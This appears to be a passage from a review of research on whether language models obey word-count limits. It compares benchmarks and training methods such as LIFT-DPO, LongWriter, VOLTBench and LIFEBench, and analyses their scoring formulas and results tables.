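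| Llama 2 70B Chat | 15.1% → 2.7% | 10.4% → 14.2% | 12% → 15% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.1% → 3.1% | 25.1% → 25.6% | 27% → 26% |

The Llama 2 base model's win rate tripled, almost entirely because fewer of its answers lost automatically. Among answers that reached the judge, the win rate barely changed. LIFT taught the models to keep to the limit without making their answers noticeably better or worse by this measure.

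The comparisons between preferred and rejected answers were essential to the training. The published version of *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* also reports results for models trained only to imitate the preferred answers to prompts with length limits. After this training, the Llama 2 base model broke 46.7% of limits, and Llama 2 Chat broke 50.5%, up from 28.2% before the training.

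#### Other wordings and minimums

All the limits in the training data were worded with the benchmark's template, so a low violation rate could mean only that the model had learned that one sentence. The published version therefore also tests the models on the 22 IFEval prompts that set a maximum number of words and the 22 that set a maximum number of sentences. The Llama 3 base model broke 63.6% of the word maximums after standard DPO and 16.7% after LIFT-DPO. For sentence maximums, which were not in the training data, the rate fell from 48.5% to 22.7%. The improvement for Llama 3 8B Instruct was smaller, from 31.8% to 25.8% for words and from 13.6% to 9.1% for sentences. With 22 prompts of each kind, a single prompt changes the rate by 4.5 percentage points, so the smaller improvements are weak evidence.

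LIFT also works for minimums. When the template asked for "at least" a certain number of words, Llama 3 8B Instruct fell short in 18.0% of its answers. After LIFT-DPO training with minimum limits, it fell short in 3.2%.

The researchers also ran a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with limits of 10% to 90% of the length of the reference solution. The LIFT-DPO model never exceeded a limit, but the researchers report only violations, not whether the answers were correct. An answer giving only the final number would have met almost any limit, so the result does not show that the model could still solve the problems in so few words.

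#### The cost in quality

Yuan and colleagues found that training models to respect limits did not generally worsen their answers to prompts without limits, but the results for individual models were mixed. On the ordinary AlpacaEval 2 prompts, LIFT-DPO changed the win rate by between −3.1 and +1.3 percentage points compared with standard DPO. The largest fall was for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which also wrote slightly shorter answers. Its length-controlled win rate, which tries to correct for answer length, hardly changed, but the length-controlled rate for Llama 2 Chat fell from 23.3% to 20.5%.

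Cai and colleagues disagree. They extended the method to include minimums, called it LIFT-plus, and compared it with standard DPO on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On prompts without a limit, LIFT-plus lowered the win rate for three models by between 2 and 6 percentage points and raised it by 5 for the fourth. On these prompts, it also made the answers 25% to 64% shorter. Some of the fall in win rate may reflect length alone, because the judge tends to prefer long answers. The shortening is a more direct sign that the training affected responses to ordinary requests.

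Their alternative keeps the answer the same and changes the prompt. The model learns that a long answer suits the plain request better than the same request with a limit the answer exceeds. It also learns that an answer suits a request with a limit it meets better than the same request with no limit. In their tests, this raised all four models' win rates on ordinary prompts by 12 to 22 percentage points over standard DPO. A model can therefore be taught about length without the loss of quality seen under LIFT-plus.

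### Moving the length-controlled win rate

*SP^2DPO* (2026) explains that the regression in AlpacaEval 2 estimates what a model's win rate would be if both answers were equally long. If this fully removed the influence of length, asking the same model for longer or shorter answers would change the estimate only to the extent that the answers got better or worse.

Yuan and colleagues obtained their range of 23% to 29% with Llama 3 8B Instruct after LIFT-DPO, because it could reliably produce answers of different lengths. They scaled the limits in the AlpacaEval prompts up or down and calculated the length-controlled win rate each time. At the best length, the model scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a larger commercial model. Without LIFT-DPO, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 Instruct scored 22.9% and 34.4%. Changing the requested length therefore changed the win rate by up to about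 6 points, roughly half the 11.5-point gap between those two versions.

This does not prove that the regression is at fault, because an 18-word answer may be worse than a 150-word one, and a correction for length should not hide that. But a developer can raise the score without knowing the reason, by finding the length that scores best and training the model to write at that length.

The limits in AlpacaEval-LI prevent padding only when it would push a response over the limit. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* attributes much of the judges' preference for longer answers to the extra information they contain. A model that writes 175 words under a limit of 180 can include more information than one that writes 100, and the judge, which does not see the limit, has no reason to reward the shorter answer for being concise. The best strategy is therefore to write as close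 to the limit as possible without exceeding it.

### What the two scores miss

The violation rate does not penalize responses that are far too short. A model that answered every request with "Yes." would have a violation rate of zero on both benchmarks. Its win rate would be low, because the judge would prefer almost any real answer. If a paper reports only violation rates, readers cannot tell whether a model controls its length or simply writes short responses.

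The limits also differ from many that users set because they come from the lengths of particular answers. A prompt may ask for at most 183 words where a person would say 200. Most limits lie between 50 and 300 words, which covers a typical chat reply but neither a one-line summary nor a long report. Within that range, GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit most often when the limit was above 200 words. However, a prompt has a high limit only because all three limit-setting models wrote long answers to it. The size of the limit therefore varies with the kind of task, so this result doesn't show that larger limits are harder to keep to.

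The single template is a more serious restriction. Llama 3 8B Instruct broke 7.0% of the limits on AlpacaEval-LI but 45.5% of the word maximums in IFEval, which come in many wordings and often alongside other instructions. That difference is too large to be due to chance, even with only 22 IFEval prompts. A low violation rate on AlpacaEval-LI is good evidence that a model responds to that template at limits a strong model can easily meet, but it does not reliably predict how well the model will keep to other maximums.

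The limits are strict enough to be a useful test, since six of the eight models in the table exceeded more than three quarters of them by default. Comparing responses with and without the length instruction directly measures its effect.

### Newer models

The violation rates above describe models from 2023 and 2024, and later researchers have mostly changed the benchmarks or, as in *LARFT*, used others.

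Xie and Lee tested newer models on the MT-Bench-LI questions but replaced the maximums with exact targets. With a plain instruction, before they added the countdown markers that their paper proposes, the models did as follows:

| Model | Exact-match rate | Average miss | Average miss as a share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 46.9% | 2.8 words | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 9.9 words | 6.3% |
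| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.6% | 14.9 words | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.4% | 11.0 words | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0% | 45.2 words | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 23.0 words | 15.7% |

These figures cannot be converted into violation rates because they combine answers that were too long with answers that were too short. But they may explain why GPT-4o exceeded 39.2% of the maximums on the original MT-Bench-LI. A model that targets the limit itself and misses by about ten words in either direction will exceed it nearly half the time. It would have to count more accurately or target a shorter length to stay within the maximum reliably. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 both reason before answering, but their results differ greatly, so reasoning alone does not guarantee accuracy.

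Evidence on models from 2026 comes from *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of research reports rather than chat prompts. It set a target of 1,200 words for seven models on 24 reports each. Average lengths ranged from 1,035 words for Gemma 4 31B to 1,496 for GLM 5.2, and Qwen3.8 Max averaged 1,198, down from 2,252 without the target. Except for Qwen3.8 Max, the models that normally wrote more than 1,200 words still averaged above the target, and the two that normally wrote less still averaged below it. An average close to 1,200 may include individual reports that were much too long or too short.

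## Benchmarks that ask for thousands of words

Models often exceed the short limits in AlpacaEval-LI, but they usually fall short when the target is several thousand words. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as a 10,000-word article on the history of the Roman Empire. The models' average output levelled off at around 2,000 words, even when the requested length was far greater. In WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, users explicitly request a text longer than that in over 1% of prompts.

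### LongBench-Write and its length score

That first test used only eight requests, each at six lengths. Bai and colleagues built a broader one, LongBench-Write, from 120 writing prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. The targets range from under 500 words to just under 20,000, with a median of 1,550. For Chinese, the unit is the character, as in LIFEBench.

The benchmark's length score, S_l, treats every stated length as an exact target:

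- If the output is longer than the target, S_l = 100 × max(0, 1 − (output ÷ target − 1) ÷ 3)
- Otherwise, S_l = 100 × max(0, 1 − (target ÷ output − 1) ÷ 2)

Suppose the target is 3,000 words and the model writes 1,500. The target is twice the output, so the score is 100 × (1 − 1 ÷ 2) = 50. An answer of 6,000 words, twice the target, scores 67. The score falls to zero at a third of the target (1,000 words) or four times the target (12,000 words). Bai and colleagues penalize short answers more because they consider them worse for users.

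S_l is lenient near the target. An answer 10% too short scores 94, although it would fail any minimum in IFEval. The table gives the average number of words models wrote for each range of targets, with S_l in brackets.

| Model | Under 500 | 500 to 2,000 | 2,000 to 4,000 | 4,000 to 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average target | 294 | 894 | 2,477 | 8,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 357 (87.0) | 927 (93.6) | 1,891 (81.3) | 2,399 (26.0) |
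| GPT-4o | 358 (91.0) | 885 (91.4) | 1,515 (65.5) | 1,549 (5.6) |
| GPT-4o mini | 331 (92.8) | 884 (91.7) | 2,218 (61.7) | 1,631 (5.9) |
| Mistral Large | 321 (90.1) | 850 (89.2) | 1,626 (66.5) | 1,685 (9.3) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 331 (88.6) | 709 (85.0) | 880 (18.7) | 1,427 (3.8) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 291 (92.0) | 660 (81.2) | 778 (12.3) | 907 (0) |
| LongWriter-9B-DPO | 317 (82.5) | 1,005 (81.7) | 2,972 (76.8) | 8,598 (90.3) |

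Bai and colleagues trained the model in the last row to write long texts. Of the nine other models they tested, eight wrote more than the target on average in the shortest range, and all nine wrote less in both ranges above 2,000 words. This fits the claim that models overshoot short targets and undershoot long ones, but the two errors differ greatly in size. GPT-4o's average was 22% above the average target in the shortest range and 81% below it in the longest.

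Output maximums explain only some of the shortfall, because most of these models stopped before reaching theirs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could produce at most 4,096 tokens per answer, or roughly 3,000 English words, so they could not meet the English targets in the last column. GPT-4o mini could produce 16,384 tokens but wrote hardly more than GPT-4o.

### Short training examples as a cause

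Bai and colleagues attribute the ceiling to supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a model to imitate example answers. Few of those examples are longer than 2,000 words. To test this, they took 180,000 fine-tuning examples for GLM-4-9B, an open model, and made three training sets by removing every answer above a certain length:

| Longest answer kept | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training |
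|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The second and third sets differ by only 1.9% of the examples, but the longest output doubled. This is strong evidence that a small number of long examples can determine how much this model writes. The explanation is less certain for commercial models, because their developers rarely publish their fine-tuning data.

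The researchers then wrote a program, AgentWrite, that has GPT-4o plan a text with a word count for each paragraph and write the paragraphs one by one, with the earlier ones in view. GPT-4o could produce about 20,000 words this way, and its S_l for the longest targets rose from 5.6 to 86.8. They used AgentWrite to create 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words. Adding these to the fine-tuning data raised GLM-4-9B's score for the longest targets from 0 to 80.3, and the trained models could write 10,000 to 20,000 words in one answer.

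Another 6,000 examples, also of 2,000 to 32,000 words, paired existing texts from pretraining data with instructions that a language model had invented to fit them. The model trained on these examples, however, still scored 0 for the longest targets. Bai and colleagues blame messy source texts and instructions unlike those of real users. This result shows that the kind of long-output data also matters, although their abstract says that such data is all a developer needs.

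The training could also make models overshoot. For targets between 2,000 and 4,000 words, which averaged 2,477, LongWriter-8B (based on Llama 3.1) wrote 4,373 words on average.

### LongWeave: targets from 1k to 8k

*LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on seven tasks, including writing a biography from a list of facts, reporting on sales data and repairing Python code. Each task has 200 prompts at each of four target lengths. The table shows the average output length of nine models and their overall task scores out of 100.

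| Model | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 728 | 2,208 | 2,837 | 3,751 | 46 |
| LongWriter-9B | 1,791 | 2,156 | 2,896 | 3,277 | 22 |
| o3-mini | 1,057 | 2,136 | 2,959 | 2,948 | 48 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,089 | 2,594 | 2,649 | 2,607 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,243 | 1,831 | 2,341 | 2,516 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 700 | 1,139 | 1,749 | 2,385 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 874 | 1,272 | 1,405 | 1,585 | 37 |
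| DeepSeek-R1 | 559 | 747 | 1,078 | 1,558 | 55 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 650 | 803 | 917 | 948 | 42 |

Xiao and colleagues list output lengths for 26 model versions. Nine of them averaged more than the target at 1k, five at 2k, and none at 4k or 8k. Qwen3-14B had the highest average at 8k, 3,751, which is less than half the target. Most models wrote too little even at 1k, so short targets do not always produce overshoot.

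The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the paper uses units inconsistently. It mostly gives targets and outputs in tokens, but a sample prompt sets the length at "around 1024 words". If the targets were in words, most models could not have reached the longest one, because the researchers capped their output at 8,192 tokens. If the targets were in tokens and the outputs in words, the shortfall is smaller than it looks, particularly in a task where the model writes a dictionary of 32-character keys, since each "word" takes many tokens. Neither possibility explains why GPT-4o's output grew by only 46% while the target grew eightfold.

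Models that wrote more did not generally do better. DeepSeek-R1 had the best task score and some of the shortest answers, while LongWriter-9B and Phi-4-mini wrote far more and scored less than half as much. Output length is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has done a long task. But this comparison between different models doesn't show that a given model would do worse if it wrote more, because several of the wordiest are small and weak in other ways.

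Xiao and colleagues also classified the failures in 1,400 outputs from Qwen3-32B. They attributed 12.4% to poor length control and 17.0% to reasoning that never finished, which left too little room for the answer. A short answer from a reasoning model may therefore have been cut off.

### Variation between runs of the same prompt

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary in ways that an average does not show. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures this variation with VOLTBench, a benchmark that runs each prompt five times. The prompts ask for 5 to 500 sections, such as chapters of a novel, days of a diary, floors of a building or Python functions. The story prompts set a minimum length for each chapter, and the largest requests come to about 100,000 words.

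Two of the measures concern total length:

- length variation coefficient = standard deviation of the lengths ÷ average length
- mean length accuracy = 100 × (1 − distance of the average from the target ÷ target), with a minimum of 0

If five answers to a 10,000-word request have 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 7,000 and 8,000 words, the average is 6,000 and the standard deviation is 1,414. The variation coefficient is therefore 24%, and the accuracy is 60%. A third measure is the standard deviation of the number of sections.

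The next table shows results for 100 sections, with a target of 20,000 words in total.

| Model | Average words | Variation coefficient | Average sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% | 20.7 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 1,291 | 55.5% | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 8.6% | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 17.0% | 10.3 |
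| Llama 3.1 8B | 350 | 26.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% | 2.0 |

Every model wrote far less than requested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most consistent length, but only because it wrote under 1% of the requested amount every time. A low coefficient of variation is therefore good only when the lengths are also accurate. No model completed the task when asked for more than 50 sections.

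In VOLTBench, models fell short at much lower word counts than in LongBench-Write. On tasks with five sections totalling 1,000 words, GPT-4o mini averaged 590 words and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 437, though both were close to the target in LongBench-Write's range of 500 to 2,000 words. One likely reason is that VOLTBench prompts state a length for each section, which the model has to keep to repeatedly, but not the total.

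#### Blocking early endings

He and colleagues also built GLoBo, a method that changes how the software picks each token and needs no further training. It prevents the model from ending its answer before the last section and blocks closing phrases such as "I hope these". Once a section reaches its target length, GLoBo makes the title of the next section much more likely, normally at the next full stop or line break. If neither comes within about 100 tokens, GLoBo forces the move to the next section.

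With GLoBo, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 15,651 words in 88 sections on the 100-section task, about 35 times as many words as the base model, and its variation coefficient fell from 17.0% to 14.0%. The paper reports a 148% increase in the base model's output and a 69% reduction in variation, but those percentages are relative to LongWriter-8B. An LLM judge rated the quality of the stories at 86.7% both with and without GLoBo.

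He and colleagues also report gains for three other models, but the size of those gains is unclear because the baselines are inconsistent. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy without GLoBo is 1.7% in one table and 48.3% in another, both for 100 sections.

GLoBo keeps the output going where a cap would stop it. Because the software tracks the length and controls the ending, the result shows that Qwen2.5-7B can produce much more text than it normally does, but not that it follows length instructions any better.

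### Whether the models could have written more

When a target exceeds a model's maximum output, the model clearly misses it because it cannot write that much. LIFEBench tests the maximum output lengths that vendors advertise. *LARFT*, which also uses S_l, leaves out LIFEBench's targets of 4,000 words or more because the models it trains cannot produce that much.

Within its maximum output length, a model may write much more for some requests than for others. *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) asks for long series of entries, such as a diary for every week of the year or a plan for each floor of a 100-storey skyscraper. The shorter tasks should take about 16,000 tokens and the longer ones about 32,000. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 8,804 words on the shorter tasks and 17,354 on the longer ones. On LongBench-Write, it averaged 959 words for targets that averaged 8,000 words. GPT-4o mini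 wrote 8,940 words on the shorter LongGenbench tasks and 1,631 on LongBench-Write.

These models could therefore exceed the 2,000-word ceiling in a single answer. Asking for many separate entries may help by always giving the model something more to write. Wu and colleagues also began each prompt with text meant to prevent refusals and off-topic answers. This probably contributed, since Llama 3.1 8B wrote only 350 words when asked for VOLTBench's 100 sections.

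GPT-4o mini's results on VOLTBench point the same way. Its output rose with the target and then collapsed:

| Sections | Target words | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 590 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1,066 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 2,068 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 5,526 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 959 |

A model that can write 5,526 words for one request can write more than the 959 it produced for a larger one. Randomness in token selection isn't the main problem either. When He and colleagues nearly eliminated it, Qwen2.5-7B still stopped at about 1,300 words on a 50-section task.

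Most of these shortfalls are therefore failures to follow the instruction, though the evidence doesn't establish that the models choose to disobey. A model fine-tuned on short answers may rarely write past a certain length, even though it could with other training or a different prompt. A model that can write 20,000 words may still be unable to stop accurately at 12,000.

### Reaching the count by repetition

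Repeated text counts toward a word target just as new text does. In one VOLTBench example, a model wrote 18 normal chapters and two barely grammatical ones, then began repeating phrases such as "greatly esteemed" in the 21st.

He and colleagues measured this by counting repeated three-word sequences. These sequences made up 69% of the base model's output on average, and 4% with GLoBo. The standard deviation for the base model was 36 percentage points, so some of its answers were probably almost all repetition and others contained much less. Some models also skipped sections. When asked for 40 entries, one model wrote the first ten and then skipped to number 40, which would pass a check for only the last heading.

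LongGenBench checks which entries the model wrote, which shows that a long output can still be incomplete. On the shorter tasks, LongWriter-8B wrote 11,036 words on average, more than any other model, but completed only 46.0% of the entries. Llama 3.1 8B completed 93.5% in 8,804 words. On the longer tasks, LongWriter-8B wrote 19,925 words and completed 34.5% of the entries.

Bai and colleagues saw almost no repetition in the test that showed the 2,000-word ceiling, so repetition did not cause it. Repetition becomes a greater risk when training or software pushes a model to keep writing, so LongBench-Write has an LLM judge rate quality separately from length. But a judge can miss padding in a text of many thousands of words. Checking each section for specific content, as LongGenBench does, is more reliable.

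### Models from 2026

VOLTBench appeared in 2026, but the newest model in its tests is Qwen3-8B, from 2025. The tests above are therefore weak evidence about current models. Two papers from 2026 give output lengths for newer models, although neither measures how well a model meets a range of long targets.

*MA-Bench* (2026) tests operational planning by having models write briefs. With no word limit, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words and never wrote fewer than 5,794, far above the ceiling for models of 2024. With a 3,000-word limit, it averaged 2,333 words and stayed within the limit in all 50 briefs. Claude Opus 5 exceeded the same limit in 27 of 30 briefs and averaged 3,654 words. Models can therefore still overshoot at lengths that the models of 2024 usually failed to reach.

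*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) used much longer texts, which models wrote in parts. GPT-5's essays averaged about 313,000 characters, or very roughly 50,000 words, and GPT-4o mini's averaged about 28,000 characters. The story prompt set a target of more than 200,000 tokens in 20 parts. If the essays had the same target, even GPT-5 wrote less than half of it.

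## LIFEBench: one set of tasks at ten target lengths

LIFEBench uses the same 360 tasks at each of ten target lengths, which double from 16 to 8,192 words. It combines each task and length with three constraint types, which makes 10,800 prompts. In IFEval and AlpacaEval-LI, longer targets come with different tasks, so a difference in scores between two lengths may come from the tasks. Zhang and colleagues released LIFEBench in May 2025 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

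### Tasks and prompts

| Task type | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 120 | How to use the programming tool Git effectively |
| Creative writing | 120 | Continue a scene from a film script |
| Reasoning | 80 | Explain abnormal swings in a country's exchange rate |
| Summarization | 40 | Summarize a book extract, report or meeting transcript of 10,000 to 15,000 words |

Half of the tasks are in English and half are in Chinese, with the Chinese targets set in characters. Zhang and colleagues took most of the tasks from public datasets and had GPT-4o write the reasoning problems. They wanted tasks that a model could do at almost any length, so they left out yes-or-no questions and questions with a short factual answer.

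Each prompt consists of the task and a sentence stating the length limit, such as "Your response must be at least 1024 words long." Prompts for the same task differ only in the number and the constraint type.

Pairing every task with every length produces some odd requests. One prompt tells the model to "expand" a short story about buying a couch to exactly 16 words, which is fewer than the story already has. Another may ask for an 8,192-word summary of a 10,000-word text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined one request for a summary of 8,192 characters because that was far too long. Some of the low scores at the shortest and longest targets may therefore reflect a mismatch between the task and the target length.

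The researchers tested 26 models, counting three of them twice because they ran them with and without reasoning.

### How the Length Score works

The formula for the Length Score depends on the constraint type, with d as the length deviation:

- **Exactly:** 100 × e^(5d) if the answer is too short, and 100 × e^(−2d) otherwise
- **At most:** 100 if the answer is within the limit, and 100 × e^(−2d) if it is too long
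- **At least:** 100 if the answer reaches the limit, and 100 × e^(5d) if it is too short

With a target of 1,000 words, the scores are:

| Words written | Exactly | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2 | 100 | 8.2 |
| 900 | 60.7 | 100 | 60.7 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,100 | 81.9 | 81.9 | 100 |
| 1,250 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 100 |

A model's score is the average over its answers, so a few extremely long ones cannot dominate it. With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed the 16-word target by an average of 131%. If every answer had been 131% too long, the score would have been about 7. It was 58, so most answers must have missed the target by much less than 131%.

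The preprint's formula uses 2 as the constant for overshoot, but the scores in its appendix fit a constant of 3. The appendix gives 22.3 for an answer 50% too long and 0.2 for one 200% too long, whereas a constant of 2 would give 36.8 and 1.8. The conference version also uses 2, and Zhang and colleagues say there that they chose the constants empirically.

The published results also fit a constant of 2. When the prompt asked for exactly 512 words, Qwen2.5-72B missed by an average of 26%, almost always by writing too much. If every answer had been 26% too long, the score would be 59.5 with a constant of 2 and 45.8 with a constant of 3, and the reported score is 61.8. The mistake is probably in the appendix's examples, not in the results.

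#### The heavier penalty for short answers

Zhang and colleagues penalize falling short of the target length more than exceeding it, because a user can delete surplus text but would have to write whatever is missing. An answer 10% too short gets the same score as one 25% too long. This makes sense for a draft that someone will edit, but less sense for an application form that rejects anything over the limit, where a slightly short answer is still usable.

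The asymmetry also favors a model that writes slightly too much on average. For a target of 1,000 words, a model that writes 900 or 1,100 words equally often gets an average score of 71.3, while one that writes 1,000 or 1,200 words equally often gets 83.5.

Two models that miss by about the same amount can therefore get very different scores. When asked for exactly 2,048 words, GPT-4o missed by an average of 43%, mostly by writing too little, and scored 16.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed by 44%, mostly by writing too much, and scored 48.0. Because most models fall short at long targets, their scores drop more steeply there than they would if the formula penalized both kinds of miss equally.

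Other papers score length differently. An answer 10% too short scores 94 in LongBench-Write and 60.7 in LIFEBench. *LARFT*, by several of the same researchers, trains models with a symmetrical reward, so 900 and 1,100 words earn the same reward when the request is for 1,000.

For a request for exactly 16 words, LIFEBench's shortest target, a 17-word answer scores 88.2 and a 15-word answer scores 73.2. The benchmark's word counter splits hyphenated words, so an answer with 16 words by an ordinary count can lose about 12 points for one hyphen.

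### Results for exact targets

The table shows Length Scores, as of spring 2025, for ten of the models on prompts that asked for exactly the target length. The averages in the last column cover all ten targets, including the three not shown.

| Model | 16 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 78.9 | 77.8 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 16.7 | 75.4 |
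| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 58.0 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 36.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 49.5 | 37.0 | 48.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 55.9 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 60.6 | 49.7 | 32.8 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.0 | 69.1 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 43.7 | 17.6 | 6.1 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 69.0 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | 55.4 | 68.3 | 32.8 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 38.1 |
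| LongWriter-8B | 21.1 | 42.7 | 54.2 | 20.5 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 26.1 | 31.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 52.6 | 35.6 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 35.2 |
| LongWriter-9B | 35.6 | 37.2 | 52.3 | 30.3 | 30.6 | 45.5 | 33.7 | 37.4 |

Only the first three of the 26 models averaged 60 or more. A model would score about 60 if it always wrote 10% too little or 25% too much. At 8,192 words, no model reached 40. GPT-4o scored 1.6, which means it wrote only a small fraction of the requested text.

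Models' scores fall at different lengths. GPT-4o's score drops sharply between 1,024 and 2,048 words, while o3-mini's stays above 65 until 4,096 and then collapses. Gemini 2.5 Pro has its lowest score at 1,024 words and recovers at the next two targets, so a score at one length doesn't reliably predict the score at a longer one.

#### Direction of the misses

The next table gives the average length deviation for English prompts, with its sign, so misses in opposite directions can cancel out.

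| Model | 16 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | +41% | +3% | −6% | −13% | −23% | −36% | −48% |
| GPT-4o | −7% | −2% | +10% | −7% | −46% | −75% | −88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5% | +5% | +21% | +17% | −18% | −54% | −80% |
| o1-mini | +3% | +9% | +28% | +56% | +28% | −51% | −85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +6% | −1% | +27% | +50% | +37% | +17% | −17% |
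| o3-mini | +1% | 0% | +1% | +5% | +7% | +4% | −80% |

All six models wrote too little at 8,192 words, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly fits the summary that models write too much for short targets and too little for long ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote slightly too little at 16 words. Four of the six overshot most at 512 or 1,024 words, or at 2,048 for o3-mini, rather than at the shortest target.

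On average across English and Chinese, five of the 26 models wrote more than twice the requested length at 16 words, and 15 wrote less than half of it at 8,192 words. Seven of those 15 wrote less than a quarter.

Some of that undershoot comes from output caps. When asked for 8,192 words in English, Qwen3-235B with reasoning wrote about 5,900, or 28% too few, which is close to the most it could fit within its maximum of 8,192 tokens. GPT-4o could produce twice as many tokens but wrote only about 1,000 words, so its cap was not the cause.

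#### Training for long texts, and reasoning

The two LongWriter models, which Bai and colleagues trained to write long texts, did better than their ordinary counterparts at long targets and worse at short ones. At 8,192 words, LongWriter-8B scored 22 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B, and LongWriter-9B scored 32 points higher than GLM-4-9B. At 16 words, they scored 26 and 17 points lower, respectively. LongWriter-8B missed the 16-word target by an average of 254%. Its average score over all ten targets is lower than Llama's, so the training lowered its scores at short and middle lengths by more than it raised them at long ones.

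The longer texts were not consistently better or worse. GPT-4o, instructed to ignore length, rated English answers from 0 to 10 on five qualities, including accuracy and coherence. LongWriter-8B averaged 6.8 to Llama 3.1 8B's 7.4 when the target was 4,096 words, and 7.5 to 6.9 when it was 8,192. Each average covers only about 20 texts, so neither difference is strong evidence.

Most of the other models tested did not appear to trade quality for length. Their ratings typically peaked at targets of 512 or 1,024 words and then fell by less than a point. However, some of the longest outputs from open models were largely meaningless repetition.

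Reasoning improved some models' average scores but not others'. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 5.9 points and Qwen3-235B gained 5.6, while Qwen3-32B's score barely changed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 6.6 points lower than DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.4 points lower than the ordinary one. Reasoning alone therefore does not explain o3-mini's success.

A model's general popularity is also an imperfect guide to how well it follows length instructions. Zhang and colleagues compared Length Scores for 15 models with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. The correlation ranged from 0.64 for creative writing to 0.78 for hard prompts. DeepSeek-R1 had a higher overall rating than o3-mini, 1,358 against 1,305, but its Length Score was almost 28 points lower.

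### Maximums and minimums

The constraint type determines which targets are hard. The table gives the median Length Score of the 26 models, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Constraint type | 16 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 58 | 63 | 62 | 56 | 38 | 28 | 11 |
| At most | 86 | 94 | 93 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| At least | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 78 | 57 | 21 |

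Models easily meet a maximum of 8,192 words because they rarely write that much. In a further test with a maximum of 16,384 words, GPT-4o's answers averaged about 650 words and scored 100. A minimum of 16 words is just as easy to meet, since almost any answer to an open question is longer.

This makes the averages over all ten targets hard to interpret. GPT-4o averaged 97.0 for maximums and 72.6 for minimums, but that doesn't show that it is better at keeping to maximums in general. The average for maximums includes several targets far above GPT-4o's default length. The average for minimums includes 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 words, where GPT-4o scored 28.2, 6.4 and 1.9. The first average would be lower and the second higher if the benchmark had more short targets and fewer long ones.

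Some models did worst on "at most" limits well above the shortest ones. o1-mini scored lowest at 512 words (75.4), and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lowest at 1,024 (70.1). Both also wrote too much at those lengths when the prompt asked for an exact number of words. Llama 3.1 8B had more trouble with short limits, and its "at most" score rose from 52.8 at 16 words to 96.2 at 512.

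A high score for maximums can also hide many violations, because a small overrun lowers the score only slightly. A model that exceeds the limit by 10% in four answers out of ten and complies in the rest scores about 93. GPT-4o scored 91.6 with a maximum of 256 words, which is consistent with the 39% of limits it broke on AlpacaEval-LI. The violation rate is more informative for a user with a strict limit.

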